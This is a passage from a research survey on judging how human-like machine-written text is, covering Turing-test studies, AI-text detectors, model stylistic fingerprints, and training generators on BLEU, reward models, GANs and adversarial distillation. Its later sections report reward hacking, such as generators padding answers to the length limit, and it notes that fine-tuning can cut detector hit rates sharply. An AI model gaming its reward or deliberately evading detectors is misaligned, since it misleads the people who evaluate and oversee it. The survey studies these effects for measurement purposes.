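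Hager and colleagues' data suggest that the persona played a large part in why judges chose the machine as the human. In the 557 longer games they kept, judges were right 69% of the time when the AI had no persona and 40% when it had one. Some of that gap comes from differences between the systems, because the group without a persona included weaker ones such as Eliza, a keyword-matching program from the 1960s.

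Automatic judges that read the same transcripts did better than the people who had held the conversations.

| Judge | Accuracy on 557 games |
|---|---|
| People in the original games | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| DistilBERT, trained on these transcripts | 78.5% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% |

Personas also fooled the language models, with Opus's accuracy falling from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%. The accuracy of GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, stayed about the same. GPTZero had trouble with Eliza instead, judging it correctly only 59% of the time, while the two language models were always right. Each judge's errors depended on the clues it used. The comparison also somewhat favors the automatic judges, because they are newer than the models in the transcripts and may have seen those models' output in training.

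Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, used the same 557 games to find out which clues separate people from machines. They had GPT-5 pick the human in each game and give its reasons, and it was right 64.8% of the time. They condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as that the speaker uses lowercase, and had GPT-5 grade every conversation on each statement from 1 to 5. A logistic regression on these grades identified conversations correctly 77.5% of the time, and a version with only 16 statements did so 77.1% of the time. The table lists some of its weights, with positive weights counting toward "human".

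| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and loose grammar | 0.71 |
| Builds on what the other person said | 0.31 |
| Gets impatient and ends the chat | 0.26 |
| Admits not knowing something | 0.12 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Some of these traits, such as admitting ignorance, are good in almost any conversation. But few people would want an assistant that makes typos or gets impatient, and most would welcome good follow-up questions, which count toward "machine". The traits overlap, so no single weight means much on its own, and Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights are specific to this dataset. Still, a generator could raise this score considerably without becoming more useful.

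The score does predict what people perceive as human. Hasan and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to play a medical patient. In 326 comparisons, people playing the doctor judged which of two simulated patients seemed more human. Counting ties and weak preferences as partial wins, the trained model won 62% of its comparisons, the original 54%, and GPT-4o-mini 34%. The largest change was toward brief, casual replies. Scores on two tests of emotional intelligence showed no systematic drop, but Hasan and colleagues didn't test a broad range of other abilities.

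Turing test results also vary with the setting. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a game in which over 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes, then judged whether the partner was human. They were right 68% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, and argues that such results depend on more than the model. Machines were much less convincing in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and none passed as human in more than 38% of English responses, while human speakers did in 87%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used simulated social media discussions, Llama 3 70B fooled people more often than GPT-4o, the generally stronger model.

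### The same quality, but still easy to tell apart

Most of these comparisons confound quality with style, because the human and machine texts differ in both. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, came close to separating the two. They collected answers to questions about short stories that involve deception, irony or misunderstanding, kept only those that earned full marks, and paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same question. Judges therefore couldn't identify the machine by looking for a wrong answer.

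A simple classifier using 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, could identify the source in 98% of pairs with GPT-4 and 93% of pairs with GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were identifiable mainly because they were longer. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. GPT-5 would score only about 0.07 on adversarial success, even though all its answers were correct.

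Zhao and colleagues measured how well more than 3,800 people, each judging one pair, could tell human answers from machine answers, on a scale where 0 is guessing. People asked to find the machine's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5, while those asked to find the human answer scored 1.10 and 0.27. Many still treated length as a sign of a machine, although this no longer worked. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks as a judge, so the low human scores against GPT-5 reflect the readers' limits more than similarity between the texts.

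### When is human-likeness the right goal?

The case for human-likeness is strongest when the generator is meant to imitate people. Hasan and colleagues mention role-play, simulated patients and training in communication skills. A simulated patient who answers every question in tidy paragraphs gives a trainee doctor poor practice, because the trainee may need to learn to handle impatience or vagueness.

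Even then, the right judge depends on the use. A simulator for training doctors succeeds if it convinces the doctors, even if GPTZero flags its text as machine-written. A developer who uses simulated customers to predict how real customers will behave needs the two groups to match statistically, and a discriminator tests that better than a human judge does.

For other tasks, looking human is a sign of quality only if people write better than the generator. Kulesza and Shieber could assume in 2004 that human translations were better, so a translation that looked more human was probably better too. That assumption fails once the generator's answers are as good as people's. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, making GPT-5 harder to detect would mean adding typos, which would not improve its answers.

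Passing as human can also conflict with honesty. Jones called the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. A chatbot that truthfully says it is a machine loses at once. A high score on any of these measures also doesn't show that the text is true, since a perfect imitation would include people's errors.

Hashimoto and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to use reference texts written by experts rather than by people in general. A discriminator would then penalize mistakes that experts rarely make. This brings human-likeness closer to quality, but expert writing costs money, as ratings do. The score would also still penalize a generator for a correct answer that no expert had thought of.

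## Discriminator tests on large language models

Large language models often fool human readers, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026, discriminators trained on a model's output usually identified most of it. This was true both for small models and for some of the most capable available.

This line of work dates from 2019, when OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's output for researchers to train detectors on. That year, another team built Grover, a model that could write fake news articles and also be trained to detect them. Ippolito and colleagues also tested their classifiers on GPT-2 that year. Models have improved greatly since then, but their text has not become correspondingly harder to detect.

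### Imitating people on social media

Social scientists sometimes use language models in place of people in simulations. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested how convincing these substitutes are. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics forum, and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, then answered the same messages in one sentence, imitating the user who had replied. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

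Pagan and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier to distinguish each set of generated replies from an equal number of human messages, then measured its accuracy on held-out text. They repeated this with three random seeds and averaged the results. The human messages were a random sample, not answers to the same posts, so the test measures whether a reply reads like a social media message but is a poor measure of whether it fits the conversation.

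The models first received a description of the user's interests and style, a common method in such simulations. With these persona prompts, the classifier's accuracy never fell below 85%, so no model's adversarial success was above 0.15. The instructions may partly explain this result. The models had to write one sentence, while people could write as much as they liked, and word count was one of the more useful features for telling the two apart on Bluesky and Reddit.

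Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human-like, one step at a time.

| Step | Change in the discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add a description of the user | None, or a slight rise |
| Add ten of the user's own replies | Falls by 2 to 6 points |
| Add related posts by the same user | Falls by another 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tune the model on users' replies | Varies, with large rises for some models |

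With the best combination for each model, the discriminators' accuracy was mostly between 75 and 85% for *base models*, which have only learned to continue text. *Instruction-tuned* models, which are further trained to follow requests, were easier to detect, although fine-tuning helped them more. The large Llama model was no more human-like than the small ones. All the models were hardest to detect on X. A shortage of training data can't explain this, because Bluesky had the fewest replies and its discriminators were more accurate than those for X.

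In a last experiment, each model wrote 20 replies to every message, and a separate classifier picked the one most likely to pass as human. This lowered the BERT discriminator's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points in most cases, but never to 50%. Pagan and colleagues also tried picking the reply closest in meaning to what the person wrote. The table shows the median similarity to the real reply, where 1 means an identical meaning.

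| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best combination, least detectable of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best combination, most similar of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The least detectable replies were less similar to the real ones than replies from the persona prompt. Similarity was about as low before any selection, so most of the drop came from changing the prompt and model.

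Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what a person would say are competing goals, but their data suggest only that the two are unrelated among replies from the same model and prompt. If the goals competed, the least detectable of 20 replies would hardly ever also be the most similar to a human reply. The two coincided 5 to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. Picking the most similar reply also didn't make the text easier to detect. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault, since people's own replies to a message vary so much.

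### Five kinds of English

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven instruction-tuned open models with people in five registers, the kinds of language people use in particular situations, such as a news report or a chat between friends. They gave the models a description of the situation or topic and sampled from the full distribution, so the overly predictable wording that truncated sampling can cause does not explain their results. All the human texts predated ChatGPT, and all texts were about 400 words long.

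The discriminator was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. It used 67 grammatical features that linguists have counted since the 1980s, such as past-tense verbs. The table gives its accuracy and AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Register | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 98.8% | 0.999 |
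| News | 95.4% | 0.992 |
| Introductions to research papers | 95.1% | 0.989 |
| Stories | 92.3% | 0.970 |
| How-to articles | 92.0% | 0.981 |
| All five together | 88.1% | 0.949 |

These figures pool the seven models, so they don't measure the adversarial success of any particular generator. With about 600 human texts per register and a fifth of the data held out, differences of three or four points between registers could be chance, but conversation still stands out. The models' invented conversations were less personal and more informational than real ones. A single classifier for all registers did worse than any specialized one, probably because a feature that marks text as machine-written in one register is normal in another.

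In nearly all registers, nearly all the models used longer words than people did. They also used more adjectives before nouns, more nouns made from verbs or adjectives (such as "development"), and more clauses that begin with a word like "hoping". They used the past tense less.

No model was the most human-like in every genre. The Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles, as measured by distance over all 67 features. Nieth and colleagues also tried other wordings of the conversation prompt, which changed the distances but hardly affected the ranking.

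The task can be even easier when the texts cover a narrow subject. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier with similar features distinguished between reports written by students, experts and language models with 99.46% accuracy. It labeled none of the students' reports as machine-written.

### Telling models from each other

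Language models write differently from each other as well as from people. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right on 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then trained new classifiers on altered responses to find out which differences made the models identifiable.

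| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Classifiers can tell the models apart mostly by word choice. For example, GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". But accuracy stays above 90% even after translation replaces every English word, so the models' outputs must also differ in content and organization.

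These habits depend heavily on training data. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. The decoding method mattered much less. When Llama 3.1 8B answered prompts with greedy search and with several kinds of sampling, a classifier could tell any two methods apart at most 60% of the time. But in Li and colleagues' 2017 study, the choice between greedy search and sampling had a large effect on adversarial success. Instruction tuning probably explains much of the difference, because it tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few continuations, so sampling and greedy search produce similar text.

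The differences are smaller when the task constrains the output more. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied Sun and colleagues' method to research-paper abstracts that models had polished. Classifiers were right about 80 to 90% of the time with two models and about 60% with four. For the older models, accuracy was generally higher when the prompt was longer.

These habits are one more reason to train a new discriminator for each generator.

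### Frontier models in 2026

Pagan and colleagues tested mostly small models, the largest of which dates from 2024. Tests on more capable models have found similar or higher accuracies.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) took 10,272 published short stories, used a language model to infer a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. A discriminator based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, read at most the first 512 tokens of each and scored 99.9% on macro-F1, which combines missed texts and false alarms for both classes and is 100% when there are no errors. Part of this score may come from trivial clues, since the human stories came from a collection of e-books, and scanned or converted books can contain formatting that no model would produce.

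A second classifier avoided most such clues. Russell and colleagues had a language model answer 304 questions about each story, such as how often the story jumps in time. Using only the answers to the 257 questions that don't concern style, the classifier still scored 93.2%. They also had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose. The classifier's score on those stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

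Short texts that imitate a particular person are only slightly harder to detect. In *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received one writing sample from each of 81 people and wrote letters, speeches and apologies in that person's style. Linear classifiers, trained separately for each model and tested on people not seen in training, reached an AUC of 0.931 for GPT-5.5 and 0.952 for Opus. The AUC was 0.999 for o4-mini, an older model that had received no writing sample.

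GPT-5.5 and Opus probably share stylistic features that human writing lacks. A classifier trained on Opus separated GPT-5.5's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.913. It could hardly have learned to rely on length, because a classifier given only the length of a text had an AUC of 0.517 for Opus. This suggests that length matters less for detecting GPT-5.5 than Maier and colleagues concluded. They attributed its detection mostly to length because the length-only classifier had an AUC of 0.880 for GPT-5.5.

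In the same test, the classifier trained on GPT-5.5 had an AUC of 0.888 on Opus's texts, compared with 0.952 for the one trained on Opus. A developer who reused the GPT-5.5 classifier instead of retraining it would have thought Opus more human-like than it was. These figures are not very precise because the test used only 162 human texts.

### Discriminators and general detectors

A discriminator for adversarial evaluation is trained on text from the generator it judges, whereas a *general AI-text detector*, such as the ones schools and publishers use, has to recognize text from models that may not be represented in its training data. The detector also has to keep false alarms very rare, because each one may be an accusation against a real person. Adversarial success treats false alarms and missed machine text as equally bad.

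Two detectors can score very differently on the same text. On the stories that ModernBERT classified almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues found that Binoculars, a general detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models, scored only 55.9%. Someone who used Binoculars to evaluate the five story-writing models would have concluded that they wrote very much like people.

The best general detectors now do much better than that. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and several language models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.) The language models were given only a document and asked to judge who wrote it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687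 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

This ability is recent. On a smaller sample that included AI-edited texts, GPT-4o, from 2024, identified the source of the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. The models may have seen some of the public datasets in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories from after their training data ended was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction.

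Other tests of commercial detectors found similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly labeled all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent frontier models. With no mistakes in 200 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 older web pages used as a human control. Pangram 4 was weaker outside English, where it detected 71% of machine texts, but an open detector detected only 36%.

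AI-edited text is harder for every judge to identify than fully generated text. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, even Fable 5.2 recognized the prose as a model's only 81% of the time. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) likewise found that simple style features distinguish AI-edited text from human text much less well than they distinguish fully generated text.

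If a general detector reliably catches a model's text without flagging people's, that text must differ from human writing. But if it misses the text, that doesn't show the model writes like a person, because the detector may not have been trained to recognize that model's output. Russell and colleagues cite work by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others in which fine-tuning models to imitate human style cut detection rates for creative writing from 97% to 3%. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned models' output might still detect it. When Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on real users' replies, new discriminators still identified most of the output.

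Detectors can also recognize a company's style without being able to identify the exact model. Desai and colleagues asked language models to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output. Recognizing a company's style doesn't show whether its newest model writes more like people than the previous one did.

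### Why text can be easy to detect and good to read

A classifier can combine many differences that are each too small for a reader to notice. Suppose a feature such as average word length varies by the same amount in human and generated text and follows a normal distribution in both, but the averages differ by $d$ standard deviations. The best accuracy possible with that feature alone is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $k$ independent features that differ by $d_1, \dots, d_k$, it is

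$$\Phi\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_k^2}\right).$$

A classifier using one feature that differs by half a standard deviation between human and machine text can reach only 60% accuracy. With 67 such features, the number Nieth and colleagues used, it could reach 98% if the features were independent. Real features overlap, so the true gain is smaller, but the example shows how text with no conspicuous fault can be easy to identify.

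Some individual style features differ greatly between human and generated text. Shan and colleagues compared 14 such features in text by people and eight open models. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary, by about two standard deviations on average, which by the formula would allow 84% accuracy with that feature alone. Part of this difference may come from length, since longer texts repeat more words. GPT-2's text with top-k sampling differed in the opposite direction, and was detectable because it used common words too often. Using all 14 features, Shan and colleagues' classifiers were over 90% accurate for every model except GPT-OSS 120B, where accuracy was 79%. Despite their varied vocabulary, texts by the same model can still be too similar to each other. Nieth and colleagues found less variation between generated texts than between human ones in four of the five registers.

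The clues that reveal machine-written text also change when developers try to remove them. In Pagan and colleagues' first experiment, hashtags and emoji were among the best clues on X. After they improved the prompts, average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms, though the emotional tone of the replies still helped identify the models. A discriminator trained before the change would have relied partly on clues that no longer worked. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) tested 2024 models' imitations of literary and political authors and found that the most reliable clue was the predictability of the text.

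Few readers would mind most of the differences these classifiers detect. In Sun and colleagues' data, a classifier can tell GPT-4o's responses from Claude's with 99.3% accuracy, but this doesn't show which model gives better answers. Instruction tuning makes models more useful, but Pagan and colleagues found that it also makes their text easier to detect. Nieth and colleagues note that the texts closest to human writing in their grammar aren't necessarily fluent, correct or convincing.

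Other cues point to faults that an editor might well object to. In Russell and colleagues' stories, the narrator explained the theme in 77% of the machine versions and 52% of the human ones, and 79% of the machine stories and 57% of the human ones had no subplots. A developer who looked only at the discriminator's accuracy would not know whether it came from flaws like these or from the way a model formats its quotation marks.

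## What happens when generators are trained to raise each score

Most of the tests so far scored existing texts. Training a generator to raise the score is a harder test, because the generator may write texts unlike any in those tests, including bad ones that score well. If people prefer the results, the score measured something they value, at least for that generator. If the score rises but people see no improvement, developers shouldn't use it as a target.

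### Training on a score

Most recent experiments use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator writes a group of $N$ outputs for the same prompt, usually four or eight. Each output's score is its reward $r_i$, and training uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}.$$

Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest become less likely. A penalty usually keeps the generator from moving too far from its starting point. $A_i$ only compares outputs within a group, so it is unaffected if every answer to a prompt gets a low score.

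*Supervised fine-tuning*, the simpler alternative, raises the probability of the reference texts word by word, without scoring anything the generator writes. It is the natural comparison for a BLEU reward because both use the same references.

### BLEU as a reward

BLEU did surprisingly well as a reward when Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used it to train models to follow instructions. They first checked how often BLEU scores matched people's preferences on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. Other language models supplied the references, and the answer with the higher BLEU score against them counted as the preferred one. The researchers left out cases that users had called a tie, so guessing would be right half the time.

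| Method of picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5 0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

With 889 prompts, each figure has a margin of about three points, so BLEU with five good references may be as accurate as the reward model. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU reached over 72% agreement. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer that had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. The matching n-grams included both the requested format and the right number. Agreement was poor in mathematics,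 probably because people can write the same result in many ways.

Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 for which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference, and people wrote about 45% of the references in the full pool. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
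|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

(Llama had some fine-tuning before the comparison began, because the original model could barely follow instructions.)

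Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model for all three generators. Random rewards didn't help, so the gain came from the BLEU scores. But fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of steps worked about as well or better. The experiment shows that BLEU can be a useful training signal when the references are good, but not that it works better than simply imitating them.

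Two people also compared the BLEU-trained 7B model with the one trained on the reward model, on 120 prompts. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These percentages count ties in BLEU's favor, so the BLEU-trained model would score above 50% even if the two models were equally good. The raters were co-authors, though they didn't know which model had written which answer. The result is consistent with the models being roughly equal and doesn't show that either is better.

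Chang and colleagues worried that training on one reference might hurt creative writing. On a benchmark's creative tasks, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored 66.7, the one trained with the reward model 67.2, and the untrained model 51.3. On an automatic check of facts in long answers, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on two of three datasets.

### Why BLEU can work here and fail in chat

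These results seem to contradict the studies in which BLEU barely agreed with ratings of chat replies. Part of the difference could lie in the unit of measurement, since 74.2% agreement on pairs is not the same as a correlation of 0.742. If scores and ratings are roughly normal, a correlation of $r$ puts a share

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

of pairs in the right order. A correlation of 0.21, BLEU-2's result with five references in Gupta and colleagues' study of everyday conversation, corresponds to about 57%. Leaving out ties makes the Chatbot Arena task easier, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

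The references were also better. Gupta and colleagues' single references were whatever a person happened to say next, while these were careful attempts by strong models to follow the instruction. When the references came from a weak model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer.

A good reference answer can still work poorly with BLEU. In a smaller training experiment with 1,000 prompts, references from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the 7B model's average only from 34.3 to 34.6, while Claude's raised it to 42.4. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and Claude's 300, but the generator could write at most 512 during training. BLEU's brevity penalty would therefore have applied to most answers scored against Gemini's references, and it probably outweighed differences in content.

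The tasks differ too. A request for a summary, a table or a set of facts limits what a good answer can contain, and an answer of several hundred words has far more n-grams to compare than a short chat reply.

Finally, GRPO only needs BLEU to rank several outputs for the same prompt. A correlation computed over replies to different prompts also depends on whether a score of 0.2 reflects the same quality on every prompt, which it often doesn't. Even a weak ranking within each group is useful. If a score correlates with quality at $r$ and both are roughly normal, the top-scoring of eight outputs is on average $1.42r$ standard deviations better than the group's average, which is 0.28 for a correlation of 0.2 and 1.0 for a correlation of 0.7.

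This calculation assumes that BLEU's mistakes are random. Krishna and colleagues had already shown that repeating a question can score higher on ROUGE-L than real systems do, so a generator trained for longer might learn a similar trick. The generator in Chang and colleagues' experiment started out fluent and trained on only 5,000 prompts, so it had little opportunity to learn one.

As a side effect, the trained 7B model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which opened fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency the model already had. They removed such openers before the human comparison, but they would have been an easy clue for a discriminator.

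### A learned score compared with ROUGE

Another 2025 experiment was less favorable to overlap metrics. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (not the team that proposed adversarial success) trained a small network, PrefBERT, to predict how people would rate an answer, given the answer and a reference. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 3B on each of four rewards: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, the embedding metric BERTScore, and a larger reward model that needs no reference.

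The prompts included Reddit questions and writing instructions. GPT-4 graded all the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers graded answers to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The table shows how many answers got a 4 or 5.

| Training | GPT-4 | People | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
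| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| Reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |

After ROUGE-L training, GPT-4 rated the answers worse and people rated them slightly better, though the difference in human ratings is small enough to be due to chance. The answers also became more repetitive. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so the generator apparently learned little from it.

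PrefBERT did best with the human graders, but its nine-point lead over ROUGE-L is uncertain because, with 150 prompts, it is only about 1.6 standard errors. The graders also ranked the answers to each prompt, and the win rates from those rankings were nearly equal, at 17.4% for PrefBERT and 17.1% for ROUGE-L.

Fine-tuning did very poorly here, though it worked well in the BLEUBERI experiment. The references were probably worse than what the model could already write, since many were casual Reddit answers. An overlap reward pulls a generator toward its references, so it is unlikely to help much when they are poor.

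The reward model caused the clearest failure. Although it didn't explicitly count words, its scores rose with length, and by step 60 the generator was filling its limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated the long answers as highly as those from the generator trained with PrefBERT, but people rated them lower than the untrained model's. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called *reward hacking*.

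### Text GANs

Training against a discriminator predates most of these experiments. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), introduced for images in 2014, a generator and a discriminator train together, and the generator learns to produce whatever the discriminator classifies as real. An image generator can learn directly from how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel. A text generator can't, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. SeqGAN and the adversarially trained dialogue systems, both from 2017, instead used the discriminator's output as a reward. Many variants followed, including RankGAN, LeakGAN and TextGAN.

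Text GANs were meant to fix a mismatch called *exposure bias*. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word of human text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. A GAN's generator trains on complete texts that it wrote itself, which removes the mismatch.

The early results looked good because most papers measured only the quality of single sentences. One common score was the share of a sentence's n-grams that occur in a large collection of human text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a generator could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. It also showed that lowering an ordinary language model's sampling temperature could match such gains without adversarial training.

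In a standard test, the real text comes from a fixed network instead of human authors, so researchers can calculate how likely each generated text is under the true distribution. Lower scores are better. LeakGAN scored 7.04, and the best GAN scored 6.91. A plain model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at 0.4. Its best score, 4.58, came near temperature zero, where it had lost all variety and wrote the same text every time.

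Measuring both quality and diversity is better. *Self-BLEU* compares each output with the generator's other outputs, so a high score means the outputs resemble each other. The table shows results for news sentences.

| Source | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
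| Plain language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The plain model beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's output is more varied than the plain model's but has worse BLEU, so the table doesn't show which of those two is better. Caccia and colleagues therefore ran the plain model and their own GAN at a range of temperatures and compared the full curves of quality against variety. At every level of variety, the plain model had better quality than any GAN they tested, even though they had given their GAN 300 trials to find good settings and the plain model only a sixth as many.

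When adversarial training began, the generator's variety dropped sharply, which explains how its sentences could seem to improve while the generator as a whole got no better. The measures are imperfect, though. A plain model tuned to match the BLEU of human text wrote incoherent sentences, and it needed about twice the BLEU-5 of human text to write good ones. The comparison also used scores from separate language models, which gave the same ranking.

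*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which narrowed the gap with plain language models. Its text was slightly better than a plain model's in overall consistency but worse in local consistency. The failures showed that plain models were simpler and usually better at the time, but they didn't prove that adversarial training can't work for text.

### Imitating a stronger model

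Researchers began using discriminators as rewards again once generators could already write fluent text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one for *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". They had access to the answers of their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but not its probabilities, so their method, *generative adversarial distillation*, trains the discriminator to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's rather than from human ones.

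The discriminator $D$ gives each answer a score and learns to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The student's reward is its own score, and both networks keep training. They first need a warm-up, in which the student learns from teacher answers by ordinary fine-tuning and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

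GPT-4o graded answers to 500 chat prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuning on teacher answers | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

In nearly all comparisons, human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, which language model judges tend to favor. The 14B student's answers averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, compared with 319 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher.

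The fine-tuned student shared more n-grams with the teacher but got lower grades. Ranking the two training methods by overlap with the teacher would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. When they froze it before training the student, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, the student stayed stable for thousands of steps.

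Later work suggests that the method is still delicate. *SODA* (2026) notes that the method needs a warm-up stage, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds persistent comparisons to the discriminator's training to steady the reward. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is now converting the discriminator's scores into the $A_i$ values that train the student. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so when eight answers are almost equally good, tiny differences still produce a full-sized training signal.

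### A checker and a discriminator together

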